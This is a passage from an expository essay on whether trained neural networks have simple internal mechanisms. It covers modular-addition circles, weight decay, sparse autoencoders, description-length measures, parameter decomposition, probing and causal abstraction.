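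Kumar and colleagues also give examples from behaviour. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three attempts, but failed all three with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. This suggests separate mechanisms for adding different things. It is weaker evidence about whether simple functions have simple representations, because a function that adds pencils correctly and geese incorrectly isn't simple. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake, but we can't tell from its outputs alone whether it had one mechanism for addition or several that together covered more cases.

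### Modular addition

The standard example of a compact algorithm inside a trained network is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to compute (a + b) mod 113, the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. A table of all 12,769 answers would take about 87,000 bits. The network learned a method that fits in a few lines:

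1. Turn each number into an angle. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which mark a point on a circle.
2. Add the angles, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)). This reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is correct.

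The sum wraps around automatically because a full turn of the circle leads back to the same point. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the correct answer would score only slightly higher than some wrong ones. With k = 1, an answer that is too high by one scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network relied mainly on five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer one above it scores about −2.

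This is good evidence that training can produce a compact and regular mechanism, but weaker evidence for choosing the simplest interpretation that fits the outputs. Most people would say the simplest way to do this task is to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the result is 113 or more. That describes the function correctly, but the network uses a different method. Nanda and colleagues found the circles by examining weights and activations and testing the effect of removing parts of the network.

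Weight decay is one pressure toward simpler mechanisms, since it discourages units that cancel each other out. If the output weights of a cancelling pair shrink from 1 and −1 to ½ and −½, the pair still cancels, so the network's output stays the same while the weight penalty falls. Training can therefore shrink the pair's output weights toward zero without adding errors.

Weight decay doesn't remove every kind of redundancy, though. The usual penalty is the sum of the squared weights, so a unit with one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1, has a penalty of 2. Two identical units whose four weights all equal √½ can replace it. Each supplies half of the old output, and their total penalty is 4 × ½, which is also 2. So weight decay penalises parts of the network that do nothing, but it can give one mechanism and two copies of it the same penalty. Such copies are part of what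 Kumar and colleagues call fracture.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, measured how much weight decay matters on a closely related task, division modulo 97. They trained small transformers on half of the 9,312 possible problems. In a typical run, the network answered at least 99% of the training problems correctly within 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on the other half. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Over eight runs, the median time to reach 99% on the other half was 98,000 steps with weight decay and 1,255,000 without it. All the networks eventually reached 99%, so weight decay sped up generalisation on this task but wasn't necessary for it.

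The team also tried rewarding regular representations directly. They trained a second network to rebuild the first network's internal patterns after squeezing each one down to two numbers, and penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. In the best version, combined with weight decay, this brought the median down to 8,000 steps. In networks that draw Picbreeder's butterfly, the same kind of penalty produced neurons with more symmetrical patterns, though not consistently, and the networks drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately. Without the penalty, the butterfly network was as disorganised as the earlier skull. (Two of the four authors also worked on the skull study, so this isn't an independent replication.)

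Modular arithmetic favours compact mechanisms because it follows one rule without exceptions and the training set contains a large share of all possible questions. Kumar and colleagues worry most about subjects on which a network sees few examples.

### Circles for days and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found circles in language models too. The activations for the days of the week lie in order around a circle, as do those for the months. Some of the models use these circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers moved an activation to a different point on the circle, the answer tended to change to match the new position.

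A circle is a simple shape, but it takes two numbers to say where one is on it. If Monday is day 0, the position of day d is

(cos(2πd/7), sin(2πd/7)).

The first number alone is the same for Tuesday and Sunday. A dictionary with seven separate directions could distinguish all the days, but its list of entries wouldn't show that Sunday is next to Monday. Someone who expects each feature to be a single direction would therefore miss the regularity that the model uses.

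Sheppard and colleagues mention similar orderly shapes for counting and colour in large language models, and take them as a sign of good representations. But they also cite a finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that preserved its meaning. They suggest that networks may have unified representations of topics that are common in the training data and fractured representations of rare ones. If this conjecture holds, it would be the kind of local fact that Sober and Norton asked for, and would give researchers better reason to expect a compact mechanism for the days of the week than for an obscure branch of law.

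### Why representations can look simpler than they are

Another weakness of evidence from successful interpretations is that simple features may be easier to find. In *Learned Feature Representations Are Biased by Complexity, Learning Order, Position, and More*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report several properties of their inputs. They designed the data so that these properties played matching roles. The networks learned all of the properties equally well, but those that were simpler to compute or learned earlier accounted for more of the variation in the activations.

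Judging features by how much variance they explain can mislead an analyst about which ones matter to a network. Suppose a network represents two yes-or-no features, one simple and one complex. Each is present half the time, and later layers depend on both equally. If the network writes the simple feature into its activations with strength 10 and the complex feature with strength 1, their variances are 25 and 0.25, so the simple feature accounts for 99% of the total. An analyst who keeps only the directions that explain 95% of the variance will discard the complex feature.

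A sparse autoencoder can lead to the same mistake. In the one-number case described earlier, its penalty sets a feature to zero if the feature's strength is below λ/2. With λ = 3, the threshold is 1.5, so the simple feature is kept and the complex one is set to zero. The analyst then sees only one of the two features the network needs. Quine's suspicion about the white streaks on a printed page applies here too.

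Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 follow-up, *Representation Biases*, showed that such imbalances can distort several standard methods of analysis, including comparisons between systems. It also gave the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The computation may be ordinary, but the patterns an observer sees look like noise. Nobody has suggested that ordinary training produces encryption, but the example shows how much the apparent structure of a system's activations can differ from the structure of its computation.

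*Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, a NeurIPS 2024 study of image recognition, suggests that the bias may be less harmful in practice. Fel and colleagues extracted 10,000 features from a late layer of a vision model and measured how much computation each one required. They counted a feature as simple if a limited readout could already recover it from the early layers. The features ranged from very simple to very complex, and the simple ones dominated early in training. The complex ones tended to matter less to the model's decisions, and important features became available at earlier layers as training went on.

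If this holds generally, an analyst who finds mainly simple features will still have found much of what drives the outputs. That would be a reason to expect simplicity in the parts of a network that matter most on average, but a rare decision may depend on a complex feature that hardly affects the total. The study also covers only features that appear as directions in the layer the researchers examined, so the 10,000 features exclude anything the model computes in another form.

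### Explicit and tacit representation

The evidence so far concerns how simply a network represents something. But Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) that a network may act on something without representing it in any particular place. He distinguishes a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim, which he thinks the evidence supports well, is that networks represent some properties as directions in activation space. The strong claim is that everything a network computes with is such a direction, and that each direction has a single meaning a person could understand. If that were true, a big enough catalogue of these directions would completely describe the network.

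His main argument borrows a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system represents something explicitly if some part of it stands for that thing, as a cell in a spreadsheet stands for a price. It represents something tacitly if it behaves in the right way without any such part. If a chess player looks up a stored rule about how knights move, something has to apply that rule, and if that requires another stored rule, the explanation never ends. So some machinery must do the right thing without looking up a rule.

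Smith's example is AlphaZero, which plays chess by combining a neural network with a search through possible moves. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep came out better for A. "It chose the stronger move" is a short and accurate description. But the reason for the choice may not be stored in any one place in the system, because it is spread over the whole search. Similarly, many animals act as if trying to leave as many descendants as possible, although nothing inside them represents that goal.

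He also argues that some explicit variables would have no simple meaning in terms of the input. A program that repeats an operation needs a counter to track how many times it has done so. If a network had such a counter, a researcher would learn very little from examples of text that activate it. She would have to understand the procedure to recognise what the counter was for. So even if every variable were a direction, many of the interpretations might not be simple.

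One reader of the essay doubted that any existing experiment could distinguish a network that doesn't use directions from one whose directions mean nothing to people. Smith replied that a structure that has a clear function but doesn't fit the strong hypothesis would count against it, and gave the circles reported by Engels and colleagues as an example. A defender could widen the definition of a feature to include circles, but Smith warned that this would make the hypothesis hard to disprove. Another reader argued that we should expect directions wherever a network combines properties and has to select between alternatives, because a straight boundary between two outcomes has a direction at right angles to it. Smith agreed that such theoretical arguments exist, but thought that only experiments could settle how far they apply.

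Smith later decided that his essay had been too cautious and that its title should have said that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. He now thinks the regress probably always ruled out any version in which each feature has one human meaning. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature, we still have to explain how the feature understands it. He finds it easier to defend the claim that directions are the main format of a network's variables, whatever they mean, though he remains sceptical of that too. He still regards sparse autoencoders as useful for exploration, but not as a way to find a network's true variables.

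The regress argument is narrower than this verdict suggests. It shows only that a list of features can't be a complete explanation, because something has to act on the features. Someone can accept this and still think that the weights do the acting and that every variable they act on is a simple direction. The evidence from circles and from faintly represented features is stronger against this more modest view than the regress argument is.

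Smith's practical worry is about AI safety plans that depend on a simple correspondence, such as one direction that is active whenever a model deceives someone. Researchers have found a direction that controls whether some models refuse a request, so simple correspondences do exist, and Smith concedes that there might be one for deception too. But he objects to assuming in advance that every important state has one, and he wants at least some researchers to work on plans that would succeed without one.

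## Simple by which measure, and in whose terms?

Applying a simplicity prior requires first choosing a language for the descriptions. For example, some language models represent the days of the week as a circle, which looks simple only in a language that can describe circles.

### Green, grue and the invariance theorem

In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how much the choice of terms can matter. He called a thing "grue" if it is green and examined before some future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they make different predictions about emeralds dug up after that date.

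Whether grue looks more complicated than green depends on the language used to define them. In English it does, because its definition mentions a date. But people whose language had only the words "grue" and "bleen", where bleen things are blue if examined before the date and green otherwise, would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise". Goodman's own answer was to prefer the words that people have used successfully in past predictions. That favours "green", but it doesn't help much with a newly discovered feature of a network, since nobody has used a word for it before.

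Kolmogorov complexity appears to avoid the problem, because of a result called the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x.

Switching from language U to language V lengthens the shortest program for x by at most the length of a U interpreter written in V, because a program in V can start with that interpreter and continue with the shortest U program for x. If the shortest program for x has a billion bits, an interpreter of a few thousand bits hardly matters.

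Interpretations are usually much shorter than that. The two in the earlier example are 12 and 20 bits long. The theorem allows each length to change by up to c bits in either direction, so if c is more than 4, it doesn't guarantee that the 12-bit interpretation stays shorter.

It is easy to construct a description language that reverses which of two interpretations a simplicity prior favours. If one interpretation takes 12 bits to describe and the other takes 20, and each extra bit halves the prior probability, the prior odds are 256 to 1 in favour of the first. In the new language, the single bit 0 stands for the second interpretation, and every other description is a 1 followed by its old code. No description grows by more than one bit, but the first interpretation now takes 13 bits and the second takes 1, so the prior odds are 4,096 to 1 in favour of the second.

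Only someone who already favoured one of the interpretations would choose this language. A researcher can guard against such tricks by fixing the language before she looks at the network. However, what counts as simple also differs among several ordinary languages for describing activations.

### The choice of axes

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the activation is (3, 4). If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along (0.6, 0.8), the coordinates of the same activation become (5, 0), with one nonzero number instead of two.

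Sometimes nothing in the network favours one set of axes over another. When only matrix multiplications produce and use the activations, we can rotate the activations, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get exactly the same outputs. But a ReLU does favour the neurons' own axes, because it acts on each neuron separately.

An SAE can use directions other than the neurons' axes, but it picks them to make the activations sparse, and the network may compute with different directions.

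### A thousand animals or ten attributes

Suppose a network processes 1,024 kinds of animal equally often, and each kind has a different combination of ten yes-or-no attributes, such as being furry or being large (2¹⁰ = 1,024). One interpretation has a feature for every kind of animal, so each input activates one feature. Another has a feature for every attribute, so each input activates five features on average. The first interpretation is therefore simpler if simplicity is measured by sparsity.

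The number of bits depends on the code. Picking one animal out of 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, and answering ten yes-or-no questions also takes 10 bits, so the two descriptions are equally long under their best codes. If the code names each active feature, five attributes take 5 × log₂ 10, or about 16.6 bits, while one animal still takes 10. If the code reports every feature separately, each animal feature takes about 0.011 bits per input because it is almost always off, so all 1,024 take about 11.4 bits, while the ten attributes take 10.

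| Measure | Animals | Attributes | Simpler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active features per input | 1 | 5 on average | Animals |
| Bits per input, best code | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Bits per input, naming each active feature | 10 | 16.6 | Animals |
| Bits per input, reporting on every feature separately | 11.4 | 10 | Attributes |
| Dictionary entries | 1,024 | 10 | Attributes |

Sending the dictionary also takes bits. If each entry has 768 numbers of 7 bits each, the animal dictionary takes about 5.5 million bits and the attribute dictionary about 54,000. Over a million inputs, that adds 5.5 bits per input for the animals and 0.05 for the attributes.

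None of these measures depends on what the network does with the activations. If its later layers use only the attributes, the attribute interpretation is the faithful one, but an SAE with enough entries will still score better if it finds animals. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post from Apollo Research, distinguishes features of the activations, which help to describe statistical patterns, from features of the model, which the model's computations use.

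The post's example has red and blue squares and circles. An SAE with four entries will learn one for each combination, such as "red square", even if later layers read colour and shape independently. The post says this dictionary also has the shorter description, but that also depends on the code. If the code encodes every feature separately, the four combinations take 3.2 bits per input, and four entries for red, blue, square and circle take 4. Two yes-or-no entries, one for "red" and one for "square", take only 2.

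Activations can also contain patterns that the network never uses. Suppose the inputs are pairs (x, y) that always lie on a curve, but the network treats x and y as unrelated. The shortest description of the activations would use the curve, so it would misdescribe what the network has learned.

### The forum exchange behind the example

The animal example adapts one from an online exchange among interpretability researchers. A critic of SAEs imagined a network that draws animals on request. The first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers draw from those numbers alone. The critic expected an SAE on the later layers to find "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger one to find "fat giraffe". But the right fifty numbers would make the network draw a unicorn, even if there were none in its training data. A researcher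 who had only a list of animals would have no reason to expect this.

Another participant replied that a language model is different because it does a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. Listing the attributes for every task would take far more numbers than the activations contain, so there must be sparsity between tasks even if there is none within a task. The dictionary is also limited, so an SAE that uses 1,000 entries for animals has fewer left for everything else, and may do better with 50 attributes.

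This is a good defence of using SAEs on language models, but on this account the result depends on the dictionary size, which the researcher sets. If the dictionary is large enough, the SAE goes back to representing each animal separately.

A third participant was less worried about getting the wrong units. Knowing that a network represents red squares and red circles is already valuable, and a researcher can recover the influence of "red" by adding up the influence of both. With the 1,024 animals, she would have to identify the 512 features for furry animals and add up their influence to find that of "furry".

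In a later discussion, a researcher argued that a network may use both sets of features. One part of it might respond to anything furry, while another stores a fact about elephants. The furry part has one connection in the attribute dictionary and 512 in the animal dictionary, while the elephant part has one in the animal dictionary and ten in the attribute dictionary. Combining the dictionaries doesn't help, because each already adds up to the whole activation, so together they would count it twice. Halving all the strengths would correct the total, but both parts of the network would then have connections to both animals and attributes.

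Some readers objected that if "elephant" is only a sum of attributes, the network has no separate notion of an elephant and couldn't, for instance, represent one with completely different attributes. The researcher accepted this limit but pointed out that the part of the network that stores the elephant fact still reads one particular direction, and that interpreting the network in terms of attributes makes that part hard to recognise.

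### Description length in place of sparsity

Ayonrinde and colleagues, as noted earlier, choose the SAE with the shortest description within a set error tolerance. They call it an MDL-SAE, after the principle of minimum description length, and measure the length as

(bits for the feature strengths) + (bits for the decoder).

In practice they train many SAEs that meet the tolerance, round the strengths as coarsely as the tolerance allows, use how often each value occurs to calculate how many bits each SAE needs, and keep the one that needs the fewest. They give each feature its own code because they want a reader to understand each feature on its own and then combine what she has learned, a property they call independent additivity.

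They tested this on MNIST's handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 0.015 in mean squared error and about 5 bits for each nonzero strength. SAEs with small dictionaries and many active features learned fragments and dots. SAEs with very large dictionaries and few active features learned almost whole digits from the dataset. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

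Most people would agree that strokes are the sensible parts of a digit. Sparsity alone would have favoured the nearly complete digits, so description length did better here. But these SAEs were trained on the pictures themselves, so the result concerns how best to describe handwriting and doesn't show that the shortest description of a network's activations picks out the features the network uses.

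The same measure can discourage an SAE from splitting features unnecessarily. Suppose features A and B are each present 10% of the time. An SAE could use one entry for each, or it could add a third for "A and B together" and keep the other two for A alone and B alone. The third entry always reduces the average number of active entries. If A and B are independent, the average falls from 0.20 to 0.19, but the description grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per input. If they occur together 8% of the time, the description shrinks to 0.685 bits, so the split is worth making.

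This result depends on coding each feature separately. With a joint code for A and B, both dictionaries would need 0.68 bits in the second case, so they would be equally simple by this measure.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider features that form a hierarchy. Since all birds are animals, a code can first record whether the input contains an animal and, only if it does, whether the animal is a bird. If 20% of inputs contain an animal and half of those are birds, this code takes 0.922 bits per input, compared with 0.938 for a code with separate entries for "bird" and "other animal". But the hierarchical code uses 0.3 active features on average instead of 0.2, so someone choosing the sparser code would reject it.

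### Two codes for the same activation

Sparsity sometimes fails to choose at all. A forum post that followed up the work on MDL-SAEs gives an example with three dictionary directions, where the third is a combination of the other two:

d₃ = d₂ − αd₁.

The activation d₁ + d₂ then has two descriptions. In one, d₁ and d₂ each have strength 1. In the other, d₁ has strength 1 + α and d₃ has strength 1, and the extra αd₁ cancels because d₃ = d₂ − αd₁. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly with two active features, so reconstruction error and sparsity can't distinguish them, even though a researcher would interpret the activation through d₂ in one case and d₃ in the other.

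Description length can distinguish between them if some strengths are more common than others. Let α = 3, so that the strength of d₁ is 1 in the description with d₁ and d₂, and 4 in the other. Suppose that, when d₁ is active, its strength is 1 a quarter of the time and 4 one time in 64. Encoding a strength of 1 then takes 2 bits, and encoding a strength of 4 takes 6. If the rest of each description is the same length, the first description is 4 bits shorter.

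This choice assumes that the frequencies are meaningful, but they come from an encoder's earlier descriptions of other activations. If that encoder had usually used d₃, a strength of 4 might be common and the answer could reverse. The L1 penalty also favours d₁ and d₂ here, because their strengths add up to 2 rather than 5, but anyone using it for this purpose has to explain why the sum of the strengths should determine which description to choose. Neither method checks whether the network's next layer reads d₂ or d₃.

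The post also reports a real case from an SAE for Gemma 2, a language model from Google, in which three features roughly fit the pattern with α = 0.01. Automatically generated labels described one version of the activation entirely in terms of symbols, and the other as involving expressing inability. I think this difference comes mostly from the labels. With α that small, d₂ and d₃ are almost the same direction, so at least one of their labels is probably poor. Description length would hardly help either, since strengths of 1 and 1.01 will usually take about the same number of bits to encode.

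### Measuring the simplicity of the weights

Several of these problems arise because the measures ignore what the network does with its activations. One solution is to decompose the weights instead. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, split a network's weights into components that meet three conditions:

- The components add up to the original weights.
- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
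- Each component involves as little computational machinery as possible.

They measure the last of these mainly by rank. A weight matrix of rank one reads a single direction v in the incoming activation and writes a single direction u, so two vectors are enough to specify it. For a matrix with 3,072 rows and 768 columns, that is 3,840 numbers instead of about 2.4 million. Unlike a count of active neurons, rank doesn't change when we rotate the axes.

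For each input, the method estimates how much every component contributes to the output and runs the network with only the top contributors. It then adjusts the components to make this reduced network behave more like the original, while penalizing a proxy for each component's rank to keep the components simple. Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks with known mechanisms, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons, and recovered the mechanisms with a small error.

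If one part of a network uses "furry" and another uses "elephant", their weights read different directions. A decomposition of the weights could in principle find both without requiring the animal and attribute features to add up to the activation.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) removed the need to decide in advance how many components an input may use. A second network predicts how important each component is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the component by a random number between g and 1. If g is 0, the component should be removable, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. A penalty keeps g as low as possible.

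Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, also search for the most damaging way to remove the supposedly unimportant components. This matters when components cancel. The earlier network that copies x also contains two units that compute ReLU(5x + 2), one added and one subtracted. Removing both at once doesn't change the output, so a method that tested only this would leave both out of its account. Removing just one does change the output, so the stricter test counts both as important and gives a longer account that includes units the network really contains.

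Rank is an incomplete measure of simplicity. In one theoretical example, a network contains 64 small circuits, only one of which is active at a time. The circuits form eight groups of eight, and each group adds up to a rank-one matrix. A decomposition into these eight matrices is very simple by rank, but each matrix combines eight mechanisms. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of the same problem in practice, usually where one piece of a decomposition contained two unrelated computations.

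They therefore added a penalty that is larger per use for pieces that are important on many inputs. The penalty for a piece that matters on n inputs is roughly n log₂(1 + n). If one piece does two jobs, each on 100 inputs, its penalty is 200 × log₂ 201 ≈ 1,530, while two pieces with one job each have a total penalty of 2 × 100 × log₂ 101 ≈ 1,332. They say they are not confident that this is the best way to measure simplicity, but it worked well enough.

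They applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The final decomposition had about 10,000 rank-one pieces in use, of which an average of 205 had some importance at a given position in a text. The model's prediction loss was 2.72 with all the pieces, compared with 2.71 for the original model. With only the important pieces, the loss was 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

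The short account also leaves out pieces as unimportant, though removing some combinations of them changes the output drastically. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the divergence between the outputs of the reduced and original models was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve on this result, but they don't think complete robustness is desirable. They argue that such combinations matter only in extremely rare cases, and that a much shorter description is usually worth the loss.

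Comparisons between methods also depend on what one counts. Bushnaq and colleagues compared their pieces with transcoders, which approximate a layer's computation with sparse features. They counted active units per matrix, active units per layer, and total parameters in the active units. Their method had a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity on all three counts when each method used its standard training objective, but it had no consistent advantage when they trained the methods on the same objectives.

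### The cost of relating parts to human concepts

A short description of the weights may still mean nothing to a person. Gauderis and colleagues separate the two costs by defining the description length of an interpretation as

representation complexity + interpretation complexity.

Representation complexity is the length of a description of the model's parts and how they connect. Interpretation complexity is the length of a description of how those parts relate to human concepts, so it depends on the reader. Their sum is an upper limit on the length of the shortest explanation in human terms.

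Representation complexity also involves a trade-off. Breaking a complicated part into smaller ones makes each part easier to describe, but it adds connections. With too many connections, nobody can work out what the parts do together.

Under their parsimony criterion, a new decomposition is an improvement only if it saves at least as many bits on representation as it adds to interpretation. Suppose one decomposition takes 900 bits to represent and 100 to relate to human concepts, and another takes 700 and 400. The second saves 200 bits on representation but adds 300 to interpretation, so it fails the criterion even though its parts are simpler.

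The network with ten attributes could have this problem. A few words are enough to explain attributes like "furry" and "large", but the attributes could also be ten arbitrary divisions of the animals into two groups. A researcher would then have to list which combination of groups belongs to which animal, which takes log₂(1,024!), or about 8,770 bits. The animals would be much easier to relate to human concepts than the divisions, but the network would still compute with the divisions.

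Researchers can calculate representation complexity, but interpretation complexity is hard to measure without asking people. Gauderis and colleagues suggest choosing a code that gives short descriptions to representations people are likely to understand, such as sparse or low-dimensional ones. If the code ranks decompositions in the same order as interpretation complexity, every decomposition that shortens the representation also meets the criterion.

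That guarantee follows almost immediately from its assumption, and the hard part is finding such a code. Gauderis and colleagues base their choice of code on explanatory optimism, the conjecture that humans can understand most of the important behaviour of capable networks, although their formal results don't assume it. Such a code favours representations that suit the reader, but this gives no reason to think they are closer to what the network computes, so the method needs a separate limit on error.

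## Without a limit on complexity, could any interpretation be made to fit?

Suppose a network produces a different activation for each of the numbers 0 to 7. There are 2⁸ = 256 ways to label the eight activations yes or no. A reader, meaning any function from activations to labels, can be fitted to any of them if it is flexible enough. The labels could mark whether the number is even, whether it is prime, or whether a coin tossed for that number came up heads. A successful fit therefore shows only that the network distinguishes the eight inputs.

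A restricted reader's success is stronger evidence because the reader could have failed. If the activation is a single number and the reader can only compare it with a threshold, the reader can produce only 16 of the 256 labellings. A labelling picked at random has a 1 in 16 chance of being one of them, so finding a threshold that works can multiply the odds of a real connection by up to 16. This is MacKay's penalty on flexible hypotheses, applied to the reader. This argument doesn't assume that the world, the data or the network is simple, so it is a stronger reason to limit complexity than most of those discussed so far.

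Even a probe that looks simple can be too flexible. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation and compares it with a threshold. In GPT-2 small, an activation has 768 numbers, so a linear probe can fit any labelling of up to 769 inputs unless their activations are arranged in an unusual way, such as three lying on one line. Researchers therefore test probes on inputs left out of the fitting.

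Testing a probe on new inputs shows whether it has memorised its labels, but not whether it does the calculation itself. If a network only copies its input number into its activations, a probe that tests numbers for primality will be right about every new number, even though nothing in the network represents primes. We need a limit on the probe's complexity to distinguish what the network has computed from what the probe has computed.

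### Probes

Interpretability researchers encountered this problem when using probes, which are small models trained to predict some property of the input from a network's activations, such as whether each word in a sentence is a noun or a verb. If the probe succeeds, the network may represent parts of speech, or the probe may have learned them from its own training labels.

In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to separate these possibilities. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "cat" might always be a 7, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels because they are random, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Suppose one probe gets 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, while a simpler one gets 95% and 70%. The simpler probe is less accurate, but its result is better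 evidence about the network because the gap between its two scores is 25 points instead of 5.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov replaced accuracy with description length in 2020. They asked how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. Sending 1,000 evenly split yes-or-no labels without any help takes 1,000 bits. But if a probe trained on the first 100 labels gives a probability of 0.9 to each correct label after that, the total is

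100 + 900 × log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 237 bits.

A probe that needs many examples before it predicts well gets a longer code than one that needs few, even if both reach the same final accuracy. The measure therefore penalises the need for more examples without requiring researchers to fix the probe's size in advance.

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues objected in the same year to restricting probes at all. They argued that if the aim is to measure how much information an activation contains about some property, one should use the best probe available, because a weaker probe gives a worse estimate. But they also recognized that, by this measure, the activations of a network that has learned grammar may contain no more information about parts of speech than those of a network with random weights. A network computes its activations from the input, so they can't contain more information about a property than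 the input does, and if different inputs always give different activations, they contain exactly as much.

The objection shows that researchers who restrict a probe are testing how easily information can be extracted, not whether it is there. Pimentel and colleagues later suggested reporting the full trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. According to *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), researchers never settled the debate, and the same problem affects a method meant to improve on probes.

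### Causal abstraction

A probe can find information that the network never uses. Causal abstraction instead tests whether a network and a proposed algorithm respond the same way to interventions. If they do, the algorithm counts as an abstraction of the network, which means a simpler description that correctly describes the network's causes and effects.

One task in these studies gives a network four items and asks whether the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. A natural algorithm computes "left pair same?" and "right pair same?" and then compares the answers. To test whether a network implements it, a researcher uses two inputs:

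1. She runs the algorithm on circle, circle, star, star. Both pairs match, so it answers "yes".
2. She runs it on a second input whose left pair is circle, square, which makes "left pair same?" false.
3. She repeats the first run with "left pair same?" taken from the second. The algorithm now compares false with true and answers "no".
4. She makes the corresponding swap inside the network and checks whether it also answers "no".

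The proportion of such swaps on which the network gives the algorithm's answer is called interchange intervention accuracy.

The corresponding swap is hard to find because the network has no part labelled "left pair same?". The researcher needs an alignment map φ, a function that translates the network's activations into the variables of the proposed interpretation. The map must be invertible so that she can translate an activation, replace the part that stands for the variable, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹ before the network continues. A common method, distributed alignment search, adjusts φ to make the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

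*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is. The usual definitions therefore also give each variable its own part of the network, or of the translated activation. Restricting φ to rotations of the activations assumes that the network stores its variables along directions. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this, and researchers who suspect that a network stores a variable in some other way have reason to allow more complicated maps.

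### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved that, if φ can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite texts can.
- In every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- In every layer, for each possible output there is some activation that would produce it.
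- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from actual inputs, which are the ones researchers normally test. Roughly, it holds because every input has its own activation, so φ can identify the input and attach the values the algorithm would compute for it. After a swap, φ⁻¹ can return an activation that makes the network give the answer the algorithm requires, because such an activation exists under the third condition. The alignment map therefore computes the algorithm, and the network only has to keep inputs distinct and produce outputs.

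A map might exist without anyone being able to find it, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some, using reversible neural networks for maps more flexible than a rotation. On the task with two pairs, the algorithm's variables had seemed easy to find with rotations in the early layers of a small trained network and much harder to find in the third. But with a flexible map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer. The most flexible maps also reached over 80% accuracy on a yes-or-no task in networks with random weights.

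They then turned to the indirect object task, in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it answers with the other name. Among the Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters had learned the task. Yet the algorithm could also be fitted to the models with 31 million and 70 million parameters, and it fitted untrained models of every size perfectly. An untrained network has not learned the task, so the ability must have come from the map.

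These experiments go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. But another algorithm for the first task, which begins by copying the first item, never got much above 50%, even with the flexible maps. Sutter and colleagues think those maps were still not powerful enough. An indirect-object map also worked on new sentences with familiar names but had low accuracy on names it had not seen in training, so a test set that reused the training names would have missed the problem.

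How complex a map needs to be can be informative even when the best possible accuracy isn't. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at about step 3,000 of training. A map with eight layers fitted it almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only at the end. The accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, but that they can't justify the inference formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model on the task, so even they may have supplied some of the ability.

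### Rocks, walls and computation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a version of this argument in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a simple abstract machine that moves from state to state. Suppose a program goes through states A, B, A, and a rock passes through physical states r₁, r₂, r₃ as it warms in the sun. If we define A as "r₁ or r₃" and B as r₂, the rock goes through A, B, A. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern of molecular movements in it would match the program's structure.

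The philosopher David Chalmers replied that a program also determines what would have happened with other inputs and in other states, whereas Putnam's definitions only cover what the rock actually did. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) recounts that Chalmers also described computations as having states with several components. To implement such a computation, an object must have separate parts whose causal relations match those between the components, and a rock generally has no such parts.

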